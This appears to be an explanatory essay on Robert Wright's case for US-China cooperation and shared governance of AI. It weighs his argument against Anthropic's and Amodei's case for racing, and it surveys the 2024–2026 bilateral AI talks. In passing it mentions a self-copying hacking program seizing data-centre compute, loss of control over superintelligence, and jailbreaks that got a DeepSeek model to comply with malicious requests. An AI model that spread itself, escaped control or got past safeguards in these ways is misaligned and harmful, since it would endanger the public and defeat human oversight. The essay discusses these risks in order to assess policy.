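# Robert Wright's case for US–China cooperation and international governance of AI

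## Wright's earlier ideas on cooperation between nations and global catastrophe

Robert Wright is an American journalist and author who has written about science, religion and foreign policy since the 1980s. He argues that because the dangers of artificial intelligence cross borders, the United States can be safe only by working with China and accepting more global governance, meaning rules and institutions that many states share. He makes this case most fully in *The God Test*, published in June 2026, but he had worked out most of the reasoning over two decades, before AI became his main subject.

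Wright has written for The New Republic, Time and The Atlantic, and he founded the video-interview site Bloggingheads.tv years before podcasts became popular, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*. His book *The Moral Animal* (1994) introduced general readers to evolutionary psychology, which explains the human mind by natural selection. *Nonzero* followed in 2000, and *The Evolution of God* in 2009. *The Evolution of God* applies the game theory of *Nonzero* to religion. According to Carnegie Council's *The Evolution of God* (2010), Wright holds that believers who see outsiders only as rivals make their religion exclusive and violent, while believers who can gain from outsiders adjust their theology accordingly. After *Why Buddhism Is True* (2017), he turned mainly to his newsletter and podcast, both named after *Nonzero*.

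### The argument of *Nonzero*

The title comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a zero-sum game, such as a tennis match, one side can win only if the other loses. In a non-zero-sum game, all the parties can gain or all can lose. For example, two neighbours whose houses share a leaking roof will both stay dry if they split the cost of a repair, but both will get wet if each waits for the other to pay. Each would prefer that the other pay the whole bill, so such games can end badly even when everyone can see the better outcome.

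Wright reads human history as a long series of these games. In *Nonzero*, he writes that new technologies make possible "new, richer forms of non-zero-sum interaction", and that social structures then evolve to realise the potential. Satin (2005), in *Robert Wright's gloom-defying book Nonzero*, picks out this sentence as the book's core. One of Wright's examples, retold in the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a talk he gave in 2001, is the Shoshone of North America, who hunted rabbits with large nets. Working a large net required people to divide the labour, so the technology drew them into more complex cooperation. Wright sees the same process in the shift from villages to city-states, and later to empires and nation-states. War also encouraged cooperation, since a common enemy gave the members of a society a stake in each other's success. Wright thinks that nuclear weapons, among other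 things, have ended whatever usefulness war had.

Problems such as disease, terrorism and environmental damage now span the planet, and on this theory social organisation should grow to match. "World governance, you might say, is human destiny," Wright wrote in *Nonzero*, using the term loosely enough to include existing bodies like the World Trade Organization. In *Earthling*, Wright (2023) argued that having many independent nations is good because they try out different ways of living, and a bad experiment in one does not bring down the others. He therefore thought that each step toward global governance needs scrutiny, and that nations should avoid anything centralised enough to deserve the name "world government".

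The political scientist Francis Fukuyama admired the book but denied that it settled anything in practical politics. In *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, published in The Wilson Quarterly, he pointed to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He added that most games have several stable outcomes, and that players can stay in a poor one for a very long time. Economists have argued that China did so for most of a millennium. Planetary governance, he wrote, might arrive only after nuclear war, environmental collapse and epidemics, and might then "take the form of a giant police state".

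This objection is serious because the fact that two countries would both gain from an agreement doesn't determine whether they will reach one, or on whose terms. Much of Wright's later writing on foreign policy is about how governments might turn a shared interest into a working agreement.

### Progressive realism

In July 2006, three years into the Iraq War, Wright published a long essay in the New York Times proposing a foreign policy he called progressive realism. Realism is the school of international relations that sees states as rivals in a world with no central authority. Wright kept its starting point, that American foreign policy exists "to serve American interests", but dropped its belief that international institutions matter little. Quillette's *Empathy for the Devil* (2024), a hostile essay, quotes him as calling the emphasis on international law and governance perhaps the most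 distinctive feature of progressive realism.

In passages that Grist reprinted, Wright argues that technology has tied America's fortunes more closely to those of people far away, so that fewer dealings between nations have one winner and one loser. A self-interested United States therefore has reason to accept "constraints on America's behavior when they constrain other nations as well". It would cut carbon emissions if others did, and refrain from war if others did. Accepting a shared limit benefits a country whenever the harm that others would do without the limit is greater than what the country gives up by keeping to it.

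Wright also appealed to thrift in the essay. Even if the Iraq War had made the whole world safer from terrorism, he argued, America was losing lives and spending money for a benefit that other countries, as free riders, would get for nothing. He wanted standing multilateral bodies, ideally under the United Nations, that could intervene by force and rebuild broken states. America would lead in setting them up and then pay its share, "but only its share".

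*Wright on Progressive Realism*, a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, counters that if free riding is such a good deal, realism might advise the United States to do more of it. European allies said it was already doing so by staying out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The post also questions whether Iraq was a case of free riding, since the countries that stayed out disagreed with the aim of the war. It seems right about Iraq. Wright's bargain partly answers the first objection because it is conditional, so a country that cheats stands to lose the restraint of the others. That threat works only if the others can detect the cheating, so the doctrine needs verification, a way for each party to check that the rest comply.

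Wright took up inspection in his reply to another critic, Kevin Drum, who blogged for the Washington Monthly. Drum agreed with most of the essay but could not see how it dealt with terrorist groups, which sign no treaties. In *Progressive Realism, Take 2*, Wright predicted a "growing lethality of hatred", meaning that as technology advances, people who hate America will be able to kill Americans more and more efficiently. He argued that the United States should therefore give fewer people cause to hate it, by respecting international law and avoiding wars like the one in Iraq. Even if it succeeded, he thought, its security in half a century would require "an unprecedented level of intrusive arms control" over every nation on Earth. Free-market democracies would make this easier, because outsiders can more readily see what goes on inside them (for example, in biotechnology plants that could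 make weapons) and because trade gives them a stake in world order. He proposed encouraging such societies over decades by trading with countries like Iran and North Korea, which neoconservatives were inclined to invade. Drum found this version more persuasive.

The reply is more convincing about arms inspection than about democracy. If a small group with a laboratory can do enormous harm, an arms-control system that leaves out any country has a gap, whatever that country's politics. But Wright also expected economic liberty to bring political liberty, and China has since grown far richer under one-party rule. In *Saving the Democrats*, the peace activist Metta Spencer (2006) objected that it was unprincipled to ignore people who suffer political abuse, such as the Falun Gong in China, while waiting for markets to bring freedom, though she too accepted that they tend to do so in the end.

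By 2020 Wright relied less on that expectation. NonZero Newsletter's *Introducing the progressive realism report card* graded Antony Blinken, a future secretary of state, on military restraint, cognitive empathy (understanding how others see things without necessarily sharing their feelings), international law, international governance and "universal engagement". Spreading democracy was not one of the five subjects. Blinken got a D+ for engagement, partly because he wanted a league of democracies and described a contest between "techno-democracies" and "techno-autocracies, like China". Wright and his co-author, Connor Echols, replied that arms control and environmental problems require broad cooperation. They argued that a league of like-minded countries would focus on nations that already get along and could worsen relations with the others.

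The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye adopted the term "progressive realism" within weeks of Wright's 2006 essay, but his China policy was more guarded. In *Progressive Realism*, published in The Bangkok Post, he proposed bringing China into the international order while maintaining close ties with Japan and India as a hedge against possible Chinese hostility. A government can thus accept much of progressive realism without seeking as much cooperation with China as Wright does.

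### The Apocalypse Aversion Project

In January 2021 Wright launched a paid edition of his NonZero Newsletter, with a purpose he called the Apocalypse Aversion Project. In *Introducing the Apocalypse Aversion Project*, he wrote that people in America and elsewhere were getting drawn into "mind-warping tribal combat" and ignoring threats to the whole planet. He hoped the project would grow into a book, a movement or a collection of practical resources, but admitted that he did not have all the answers.

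He explained the idea at length that year to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. The dangers he lists in the interview, *Robert Wright on using cognitive empathy to save the world*, include climate change, pandemics, nuclear arms, biological weapons, weapons in space, human genetic engineering and AI. Wright groups them together because he sees the same structure of gains and losses in each. The average nation does better by cooperating on climate change, even at some sacrifice, if the others sacrifice too. In a nuclear arms race, both sides can save money and lower the risk of catastrophe by holding back together.

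Fear of a rival makes such restraint harder. In Wright's example, someone proposes limits on how far parents may alter their children's genes, and someone else replies that the Chinese are breeding super-intelligent, super-strong people, so America can't accept limits. He also expected the United States and China to develop AI "in a context of intense suspicion", even if they avoided war.

Wright's scheme fits arms races best. Wiblin pointed out that it fits less well when everyone wrongly agrees that something is safe. For example, well-intentioned researchers might study a dangerous virus in a laboratory they all trust, and the virus might escape. Nations still have a common interest in one another's safety standards, but a treaty does little about a danger that none of its signatories has noticed.

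Wright argued that an adequate treaty on biological weapons would require every country to admit international inspectors or monitoring equipment, because a single unmonitored laboratory anywhere could undo it. The United States, he said, could not ask this of others without accepting it at home. Americans tend to see such terms as a loss of sovereignty. Wright answered that a country accepting them trades one kind of sovereignty for another, giving up some freedom from inspection to gain more control over its own future.

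Wright did not think any government was ready to sign the agreements he believed the world needed. He thought nations suspected each other too much, and that America in particular was too divided to agree to anything ambitious, with one large political faction hostile to international institutions as such. He therefore argued that people must reduce strife between and within nations as well as work out good policies. He traced much of that strife to habits of mind such as attribution error, which leads people to blame a rival's bad acts on its character and their own on circumstances. For this reason, he advised his fellow liberals to stop needlessly antagonising Trump supporters, because the more alarmed those voters became, the more they would oppose the agreements.

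Wiblin called this "a really heavy lift". He said people have been preaching these virtues for as long as there have been written records, and he saw more promise in technical fixes that a small group can build without changing millions of minds. Cheap DNA sequencing could catch a new pathogen early, and fast vaccine production could then make a biological attack pointless. Wright conceded that the chance of success might be low, but said the benefit would be large enough to give the effort a high expected value. That argument works only if the chance is more than negligible, and Wright offered little evidence on how to raise it and said he had not worked out how to mobilise people.

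### What AI added

The main parts of Wright's case were in place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and at first he added AI to the existing argument. In *The real problem with the Trump-Biden choice*, Wright (2024) listed AI after climate change, pandemics, weapons proliferation and the militarisation of space among the problems that the world could not solve during a long cold war with China. But AI's place in his thinking had already begun to change. In 2023 he was under contract to write a book about cognitive empathy when he started experimenting with GPT-4, and he ended up writing *The God Test*.

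Wright had come across the underlying idea forty years earlier and missed its importance. In 1983, for an article in The Wilson Quarterly, he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, then an obscure computer scientist who wanted to build AI from neural networks, which are made of simple connected units modelled loosely on the brain. Most researchers were instead trying to make machines reason by applying rules to symbols. Wright reported Hinton's view but did not pursue it, and he told Lichtenberg, "I was not remotely close to getting the picture."

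In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, an excerpt from *The God Test*, Wright (2026) says he had wrongly assumed that people would have to build the connection between words and meanings into a machine by hand. A large language model starts with nothing like a dictionary and develops its own way of representing meaning as it learns to predict the next word. Wright understood this only in 2023, when he read that Hinton had left Google and was warning of danger, and watched a lecture that Hinton had given in 2018. According to Lichtenberg, Wright watched the lecture because of a test he had already given ChatGPT. He described a teacher humiliating a student in front of the class, and asked what another student, who is attracted to the victim's girlfriend, feels. ChatGPT answered "Schadenfreude". One good answer is weak evidence, but Wright also cites the Stanford psychologist Michal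 Kosinski, who found that GPT-4 solved 95% of a set of classic problems about other people's states of mind, compared with 40% for GPT-3.

Nobody had designed that ability into the model, which sets AI apart from the nuclear weapons on Wright's older list. A government that builds a missile knows roughly what it will do, but the makers of a neural network discover some of its abilities only after training it. Wright expects more such surprises, at a rapid and perhaps accelerating pace. His remedies in *The God Test* are still international governance and a wider moral and cognitive perspective (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026, *Scaling Laws*), but his timetable is much shorter. In 2006 he was thinking about the arms control that America would need in half a century, and in 2026 he told Lichtenberg that people had better recognise "immediately" that they were moving too fast.

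## Why he thinks AI makes cooperation with China necessary

Within months of trying GPT-4, Wright argued in The Washington Post that AI should change American foreign policy. He published the article, *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI*, in June 2023 and ran nearly the same text in his newsletter as *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just told the Senate that the technology could "go quite wrong" and had suggested a federal licence for building the most powerful systems. Wright thought such domestic rules were not enough. He wanted a foreign policy change as large as the one that followed the diplomat George Kennan's 1947 "X" article in Foreign Affairs, which argued for containing the Soviet Union. The rival was now China, and Wright wanted policy to move "toward engagement, not confrontation".

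He asked whether AI, rather than a second cold war, should be the organising principle of American foreign policy. He argued that governing AI would require intrusive monitoring and rules that nations keep revising, and that hostile governments would find both hard to accept. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton's hope that the United States and China would see that "we're all in the same boat", as Washington and Moscow had when they agreed to limit nuclear arms.

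Wright told his readers that they did not have to believe AI might wipe out humanity. It was enough to expect waves of unemployment, fiercer partisan conflict online, better tools for hackers, and new ways to draw vulnerable people into "dark worlds". But of these only hacking plainly calls for foreign help, since a government can retrain its workers without asking Beijing. The list is a better argument for slowing down than for cooperating with China. Wright's later versions put more weight on harms that cross borders. In *The God Test* and the interviews he gave about it, the argument rests on four premises:

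1. Some of the harms that AI could do, such as an engineered pathogen or hacking software that spreads by itself, cross borders.
2. National policy alone therefore cannot keep a country safe.
3. China is the other AI power, so it is the partner to start with.
4. Racing against China instead adds dangers of its own.

Wright's argument, like his progressive realism of 2006, appeals to American self-interest. Under it, Americans would trust China only as far as their own safety requires, and the argument would still apply if they cared nothing for anyone abroad.

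### Harms that cross borders

In a June 2026 interview with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, Wright gave two main examples. AI might help someone make a virus much worse than the one that caused COVID-19, or a hacking program might copy itself from one data centre to the next, seizing computing power. He said both were possible, though less likely than widespread job disruption. For his argument to hold, they only have to be likely enough, given the damage they would do, to be worth guarding against.

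The evidence is stronger for hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that its new model Mythos had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. In most cases the model could also build a tool to exploit them. In *The future arrived this week*, Wright (2026) called Mythos a good example of a technology that no country can govern adequately by itself. He wrote that America had the most powerful AI hacker that week, but that China might have it next.

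Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes Wright's China policy but shares these fears. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state espionage. He worries more about biological attacks, which he thinks could kill millions.

### What a country can do by itself

Wright says in *The God Test*, in a passage he quotes in his newsletter, that such dangers will leave every country insecure until it has "some confidence that things are under control" elsewhere. That is true, but even without such confidence, a country can require its AI companies to block dangerous requests, and it can strengthen its own defences. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of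 2025. Once a country has repaired its software, it has less to fear from a foreign hacking program.

Defending against a pathogen is harder. Amodei explains that a virus spreads on its own, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they act extremely quickly, most of the damage happens before they can respond. He concludes that full protection may require working even with adversaries, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". This is a narrow concession, because he is sceptical of most other international cooperation on AI, but it covers one of Wright's two main examples.

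Anthropic's own evidence about Chinese laboratories also supports Wright's case. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of the 13 leading laboratories had published any safety evaluations, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models used for comparison. Chinese companies also often release models as open weights, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, so American rules do little to stop a terrorist from using a Chinese model.

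Anthropic uses these facts to argue for a larger American lead. A lead would delay the danger, which helps if defenders use the time well. But even in the better of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China matches the American advances of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. If a model at that level could help someone make a pathogen, Americans would still need to know what Chinese laboratories were doing about that risk.

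### Why start with China

Anthropic and Wright agree that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories near the frontier. An agreement between the two countries would cover most of the companies that matter, at least for a while. Wright cites the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote after the Mythos announcement that such powerful hacking tools would expose both governments to criminals at home and terrorists abroad. Friedman thought the tools could easily become a greater threat to each country than the two countries were to each other.

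In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes starting instead with a coalition of democracies that would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another. It would then draw in other countries by making membership more attractive and exclusion more damaging, until ideally the whole world had joined. China would presumably join late, if at all, so during the years when Amodei expects the most dangerous systems to arrive, the coalition would not include the only country besides the United States able to build them.

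Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but thinks they will be most productive when the United States is far ahead. Cold War history gives this view mixed support. The United States and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States had many more warheads, but they did not agree to cap their missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A government that is far behind may also refuse any deal that would keep it there.

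Rozenshtein raised a different objection, which was that America may be unable to get China to cooperate. He told Wright that even the most extreme China hawks would welcome cooperation if America could get it, just as early Cold War nuclear strategists would have been glad to be friends with the Soviet Union. Wright's premises about shared danger do not remove the hawks' doubt that it can, since a common interest does not guarantee cooperation, as Fukuyama had argued in objecting to *Nonzero*. Wright replies that rival governments can talk. In *But China!* (2026), the podcast host Kaiser Kuo sums up Wright's answer to fatalism about arms races by contrasting cheetahs and gazelles with "the rival who can pick up the phone". Wright also argues that cooperation is worth attempting even if the attempt fails, because the alternative is worse.

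### What racing would add

Wright's main reason for thinking the alternative is worse comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The three draw a different conclusion from it than Wright does. The paper considers what a great power would do if a rival came close to building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields.

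Suppose two nuclear powers both believe that the first to reach superintelligence will dominate the other, and that AI will speed up its own development, so that a lead of a few months near the end will become an enormous one. The country slightly behind then faces disaster if the leader succeeds, or if the leader builds the system and loses control of it. Attacking the leader's data centres would be dangerous, but waiting might look more dangerous still, and the chance to act would soon pass. The trailing country might begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and go on to bombing. Wright stressed to Rozenshtein that the situation is volatile if both governments hold these beliefs, whether or not they are true.

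Hendrycks and colleagues think this fear could keep the peace, because governments that know a bid for dominance will provoke sabotage have little reason to make one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. They also suggest ways to make the AI standoff more stable, such as stating in advance how governments would respond to particular acts and building data centres far from cities.

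In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, a March 2025 newsletter post introducing his interview with Hendrycks, Wright doubts that this kind of deterrence would be so stable. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a government could interpret a new data centre or a failed computer network in several ways. Each country would also need to know when the other feels threatened, and he thinks the United States has historically been very bad at that. He suspects, for example, that American policymakers don't realise how threatening China finds their limits on its chip imports. A year later he raised the same worry about Mythos, writing that Beijing might take an ambiguous sign for an attack and respond if it thought Washington might already be using such a model against China.

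*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper on the strategic case for racing, adds a technical problem. The security that protects a model from thieves could also make it very hard to hack or sabotage. A missile strike would then be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. But the paper also notes that working deterrence would prevent a race, because each side would slow the other down. Wright therefore cannot treat the threat of sabotage only as a danger of competition, because it might also persuade a leader to stop and negotiate.

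The danger also depends on what the two governments believe, and the evidence on that is thin. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, rightly calls the paper's account a forecast. Amodei does believe in something like a decisive lead. In his June 2026 essay, he suggests that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. But a month earlier Anthropic had warned against the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Without a finish line, there is no last moment at which the loser must strike. The same paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos by comparing his country to a swordsman facing a Gatling gun. His remark suggests that the fear Wright describes is not confined to Americans, though it is not evidence of Beijing's war plans.

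Anthropic believes that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. That could be right once the advantage existed and China knew that an attack would fail. But a policy of widening the lead would first have to get through a risky period, in which each step toward that advantage would give China more reason to act while it still could.

Wright also sees a political danger at home. In *The God We Deserve*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he told host Nathan Labenz that if AI abolishes jobs and upsets institutions faster than people can adapt, the resulting disorder will be the "backdoor" to the authoritarian rule that the race is supposed to prevent. The mechanism is plausible, but he offers little evidence for it. Amodei shares part of the worry. He expects public anger over lost jobs, perhaps civil unrest, and warns that AI weapons and surveillance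 could let a democratic government turn on its own people. The United States could adopt his remedies, such as income support and limits on surveillance, without consulting China. China matters here mainly because the fear of losing to it makes any slower pace hard to defend in Washington. Wright thinks some people in Silicon Valley use that fear as a convenient argument against regulation, but he doesn't include Amodei among them.

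### The case for getting there first

Amodei thinks AI will soon be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government with 100 million of these geniuses could assign ten million each to military strategy, weapons research and making drones. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country without comparable AI, since its rival's AI might find ways to locate submarines or disable the satellites that warn of a launch. And because each generation of AI helps to build the next, other countries might never be able to catch up with the leader.

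He is most afraid of what an autocracy would do with such power. Every dictatorship so far has depended on people to carry out its orders, and some people refuse. A government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would not need those people, so its rule might never end. He names the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest risk because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a surveillance state that already uses AI to repress the Uyghurs. He adds that the Chinese people themselves are the most likely victims.

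Amodei also argues that the democracies can't just stop, because authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" and he sees no way to enforce a halt. He would instead deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which he thinks could slow it by a few years. He favors racing partly because the democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead.

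Labenz gave Wright a sharper version of this argument, based on his understanding of how people at Anthropic think. On this view, making sure that very powerful AI does what people intend may be too hard for humans alone, so researchers will need powerful AI to help. The critical period will come when humans are no longer the most intelligent beings. A company that enters this period first can slow down and use its lead to get the handover right. Labenz guessed that the lead might give the company three to six months, in 2028 or 2029, and told Wright that he didn't much like the odds.

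Wright answered that the plan invites China to attack just as the lead becomes valuable, and that it relies on many assumptions, including that the safety work will succeed in the time available. He admitted that critics could say the same of his own plan, since improving relations with China is also a long shot. But he argued that if the task is so delicate, people should want more time for it, and a race gives them less. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that the strategy of a democratic "entente" winning the race is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

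Another weakness in the buying-time argument is that a lead over China doesn't give a company a lead over its American competitors. If Anthropic paused for six months, its competitors in California could overtake it. Amodei sees this and wants a common legal framework to restrain companies within the democracies, but he also says that American policymakers have largely rejected even his modest proposals. Without such a framework, the United States might gain a lead over China and still be unable to use it to slow down.

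Anthropic has said that the world may at some point need to slow down. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company thinks a meaningful pause would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Wright was pleased but exasperated. He told Labenz that Anthropic had long expected AI to start improving itself but was only now proposing to study how a pause might work. Labenz replied that people had been thinking about the problem for years, though he wasn't sure how far they had got. If a pause needs several countries, it needs China, and a strategy that treats China mainly as an opponent makes a pause harder to arrange.

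### What China wants

Much of the disagreement is about what China would do if it won the AI race. Wright says Washington has never properly examined the belief that China wants to spread its system of government worldwide. He suspects that Americans are projecting, because their own government has invaded and sanctioned other countries to change how they are run. He told Labenz that China generally does business with other governments without trying to change them. He grants that Xi Jinping has concentrated power and that China has sometimes been belligerent in its region.

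Wright told Rozenshtein that an observer on Mars, deciding which country should not dominate AI, might notice that China had not invaded or bombed another country since its short war with Vietnam in 1979. By Wright's count, the United States has done so at least once per president, even leaving out the attacks that the UN Security Council approved.

The difference in scale is real, but the statement about China is wrong if taken literally. Chinese and Vietnamese troops kept fighting along their border for most of the 1980s, and in 1984 Chinese forces shelled and stormed hills that Vietnam held. In March 1988 the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese at Johnson South Reef in the Spratly Islands and took the reef. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed frontier, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died. Wright could fairly say that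 China has fought no full-scale war since 1979 and that its clashes since then have been over land and sea that it claims. But that offers Taiwan little reassurance, because China claims it too and has not ruled out taking it by force.

Xi's statements offer evidence on both sides of whether China wants to spread its political system. In October 2017 he told the Communist Party's congress that China's path offered a new option for other countries, and that December he told a meeting of foreign political parties that China would not export its model or ask anyone to copy it. Anthropic relies more on China's conduct, citing the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang and the hacking of foreign companies and governments. It also says that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. This is good evidence that China represses people at home and is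 willing to help other governments do the same, but weaker evidence that it plans to impose one-party rule on countries that don't want it. On that narrow point, Wright is right that his opponents assume more than they have shown.

But Amodei's argument doesn't depend on such a plan. A government that suddenly had more power than anyone could resist might use it in ways it had never intended, so its restraint while it was weaker would be little guide to what it would do. Wright replies that this is true of any country, including his own. He doesn't want China to win either, and he hopes the two governments can negotiate a balance in which neither dominates. Amodei objects that even a stable balance could leave the world divided into spheres, with autocracies using AI to repress their own people indefinitely. Wright's approach means accepting that risk, because he wants the United States to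 stop trying to remake other governments. He argues that such efforts rarely work and often hurt the people they are meant to help, as decades of sanctions have hurt Cubans.

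## The proposals: talks, a treaty and international rules

On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked Wright what he would do about China if he were president. Wright first said that the United States should stop trying to govern any other country, then turned to AI. He wants the two governments to talk regularly, then sign a treaty that lets both slow down, and eventually help write rules for many more countries, though he gives less detail about the more ambitious proposals.

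### Returning to the UN Charter

Wright wants the United States to return to the spirit of the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations. He reads the Charter as mainly about aggression across borders and otherwise leaving each nation to run its own affairs, so one country may not attack another because it dislikes how the other's government treats its people. He told Labenz that the United States ratified the Charter, and that the Constitution makes ratified treaties the "supreme law of the land".

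The text of the UN Charter supports Wright on war. Article 2 forbids the threat or use of force against a state's political independence, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. The text gives him much less support on sanctions and public criticism, the main ways Washington presses Beijing over human rights, so there he has to rely on the Charter's spirit. His constitutional point is also weaker than it sounds, because American courts generally don't enforce a treaty like the Charter unless Congress has passed a law implementing it.

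Critics can object that such a policy abandons people whose government abuses them, such as the Uyghurs. Wright says the Universal Declaration of Human Rights deserves respect, but American human-rights policies "basically never work". In *Trump's accidental triumph in Beijing*, a May 2026 issue of the NonZero newsletter, he calls the usual approach "sermons plus sanctions". He admits there that Trump's indifference to human rights may reflect poorly on Trump's character, but says he would regret it more if the sermons and sanctions did more good.

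"Never" is too strong, because sanctions probably helped to end apartheid in South Africa, though historians disagree about how much. Criticism doesn't rule out arms control either. Ronald Reagan kept pressing Moscow over dissidents and Jewish emigration while he negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. Wright's case is much stronger against invasions and blockades. An American president could give those up, go on condemning the detention camps in Xinjiang, and still hope for an agreement on AI if Beijing wanted one for its own reasons.

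### Talks

Wright's most immediate proposal is for the US and Chinese governments to discuss AI and see where the conversation goes. He doesn't propose an agenda, because he expects a narrow one to widen as the dangers become more obvious. The agenda has widened a little since 2024, but the talks have moved slowly and produced few firm commitments.

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping announced an agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control, which AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits to the Geneva meeting. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

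Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda because people could misuse a model from either country to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Wright starts from the same premise. Carnegie also thought some scepticism about official talks was appropriate. According to The Wire China, American media had reported three topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned only the last kind of danger when he described the aim of the new dialogue, and China's foreign ministry gave no details.

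Bessent said the talks could start within eight weeks. In early September, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke was still writing that they might begin that month, in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). The two governments made firmer plans when Xi visited Washington later in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November and that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua kept calling it AI.

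Wright worries that one government will mistake an accident for an attack, and the incident channel could reduce that danger. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, had given the same warning about malfunctioning AI systems shortly before the Beijing summit. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though some experts thought that such working arrangements could keep problems from escalating.

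The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and had discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend the 2024 promise beyond nuclear weapons, though "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching on a weapon that then picks its own targets.

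So far the two governments have promised to talk, to warn each other, and to keep humans involved in some military decisions, but they have not agreed to limit any model or to let anyone inspect a laboratory.

Thorbecke thinks the talks should stay modest. She wants each side to learn what the other fears and how it is responding, and to keep AI safety separate from trade so that neither side can use safety as a bargaining chip. Xiao called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow work, such as joint emergency exercises and exchanges on how to test models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also favoured a limited agenda, and added that China would not accept risk rules that the United States had written alone.

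Wright doubts that narrow agreements will be enough. In July 2026 he wrote that security would require increasingly detailed policy coordination and deep economic, cultural and scientific engagement. Such engagement, he argued, would give each country a better informal view of the other, which he calls "organic transparency". He may be right about the long run, but if AI talks depend on good general relations, any trade quarrel can upset them. The United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who saw the new limits and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the détente. Thorbecke's approach better protects AI talks from such quarrels.

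### A treaty to slow both countries down

In *The coming US-China rapprochement*, the July 2026 NonZero newsletter, Wright supports a treaty that would slow the AI race enough for both countries to test powerful models thoroughly before releasing them. He was responding to Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst with a reputation as a China hawk. Harris had just said on *Last Week in AI*, a podcast he co-hosts, that a treaty with China was starting to look unavoidable.

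Harris starts from the Trump administration's decision to keep two models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6, off the market while it assessed their risks. He thinks such caution is justified because, although Fable is a version of Mythos with added safeguards, nobody knows how to stop users from getting around safeguards, and he is certain that China would do so and gain a cyberweapon. But if Washington routinely holds back dangerous models, American AI will advance more slowly, and China can use the delay to pull ahead. The United States can safely be this cautious only if something also restrains China. Harris sees two ways to do that: a treaty that the United States can verify and enforce, or a campaign to damage China's ability to build AI through "sub-threshold warfare", his term for hostile acts that stop short of open war.

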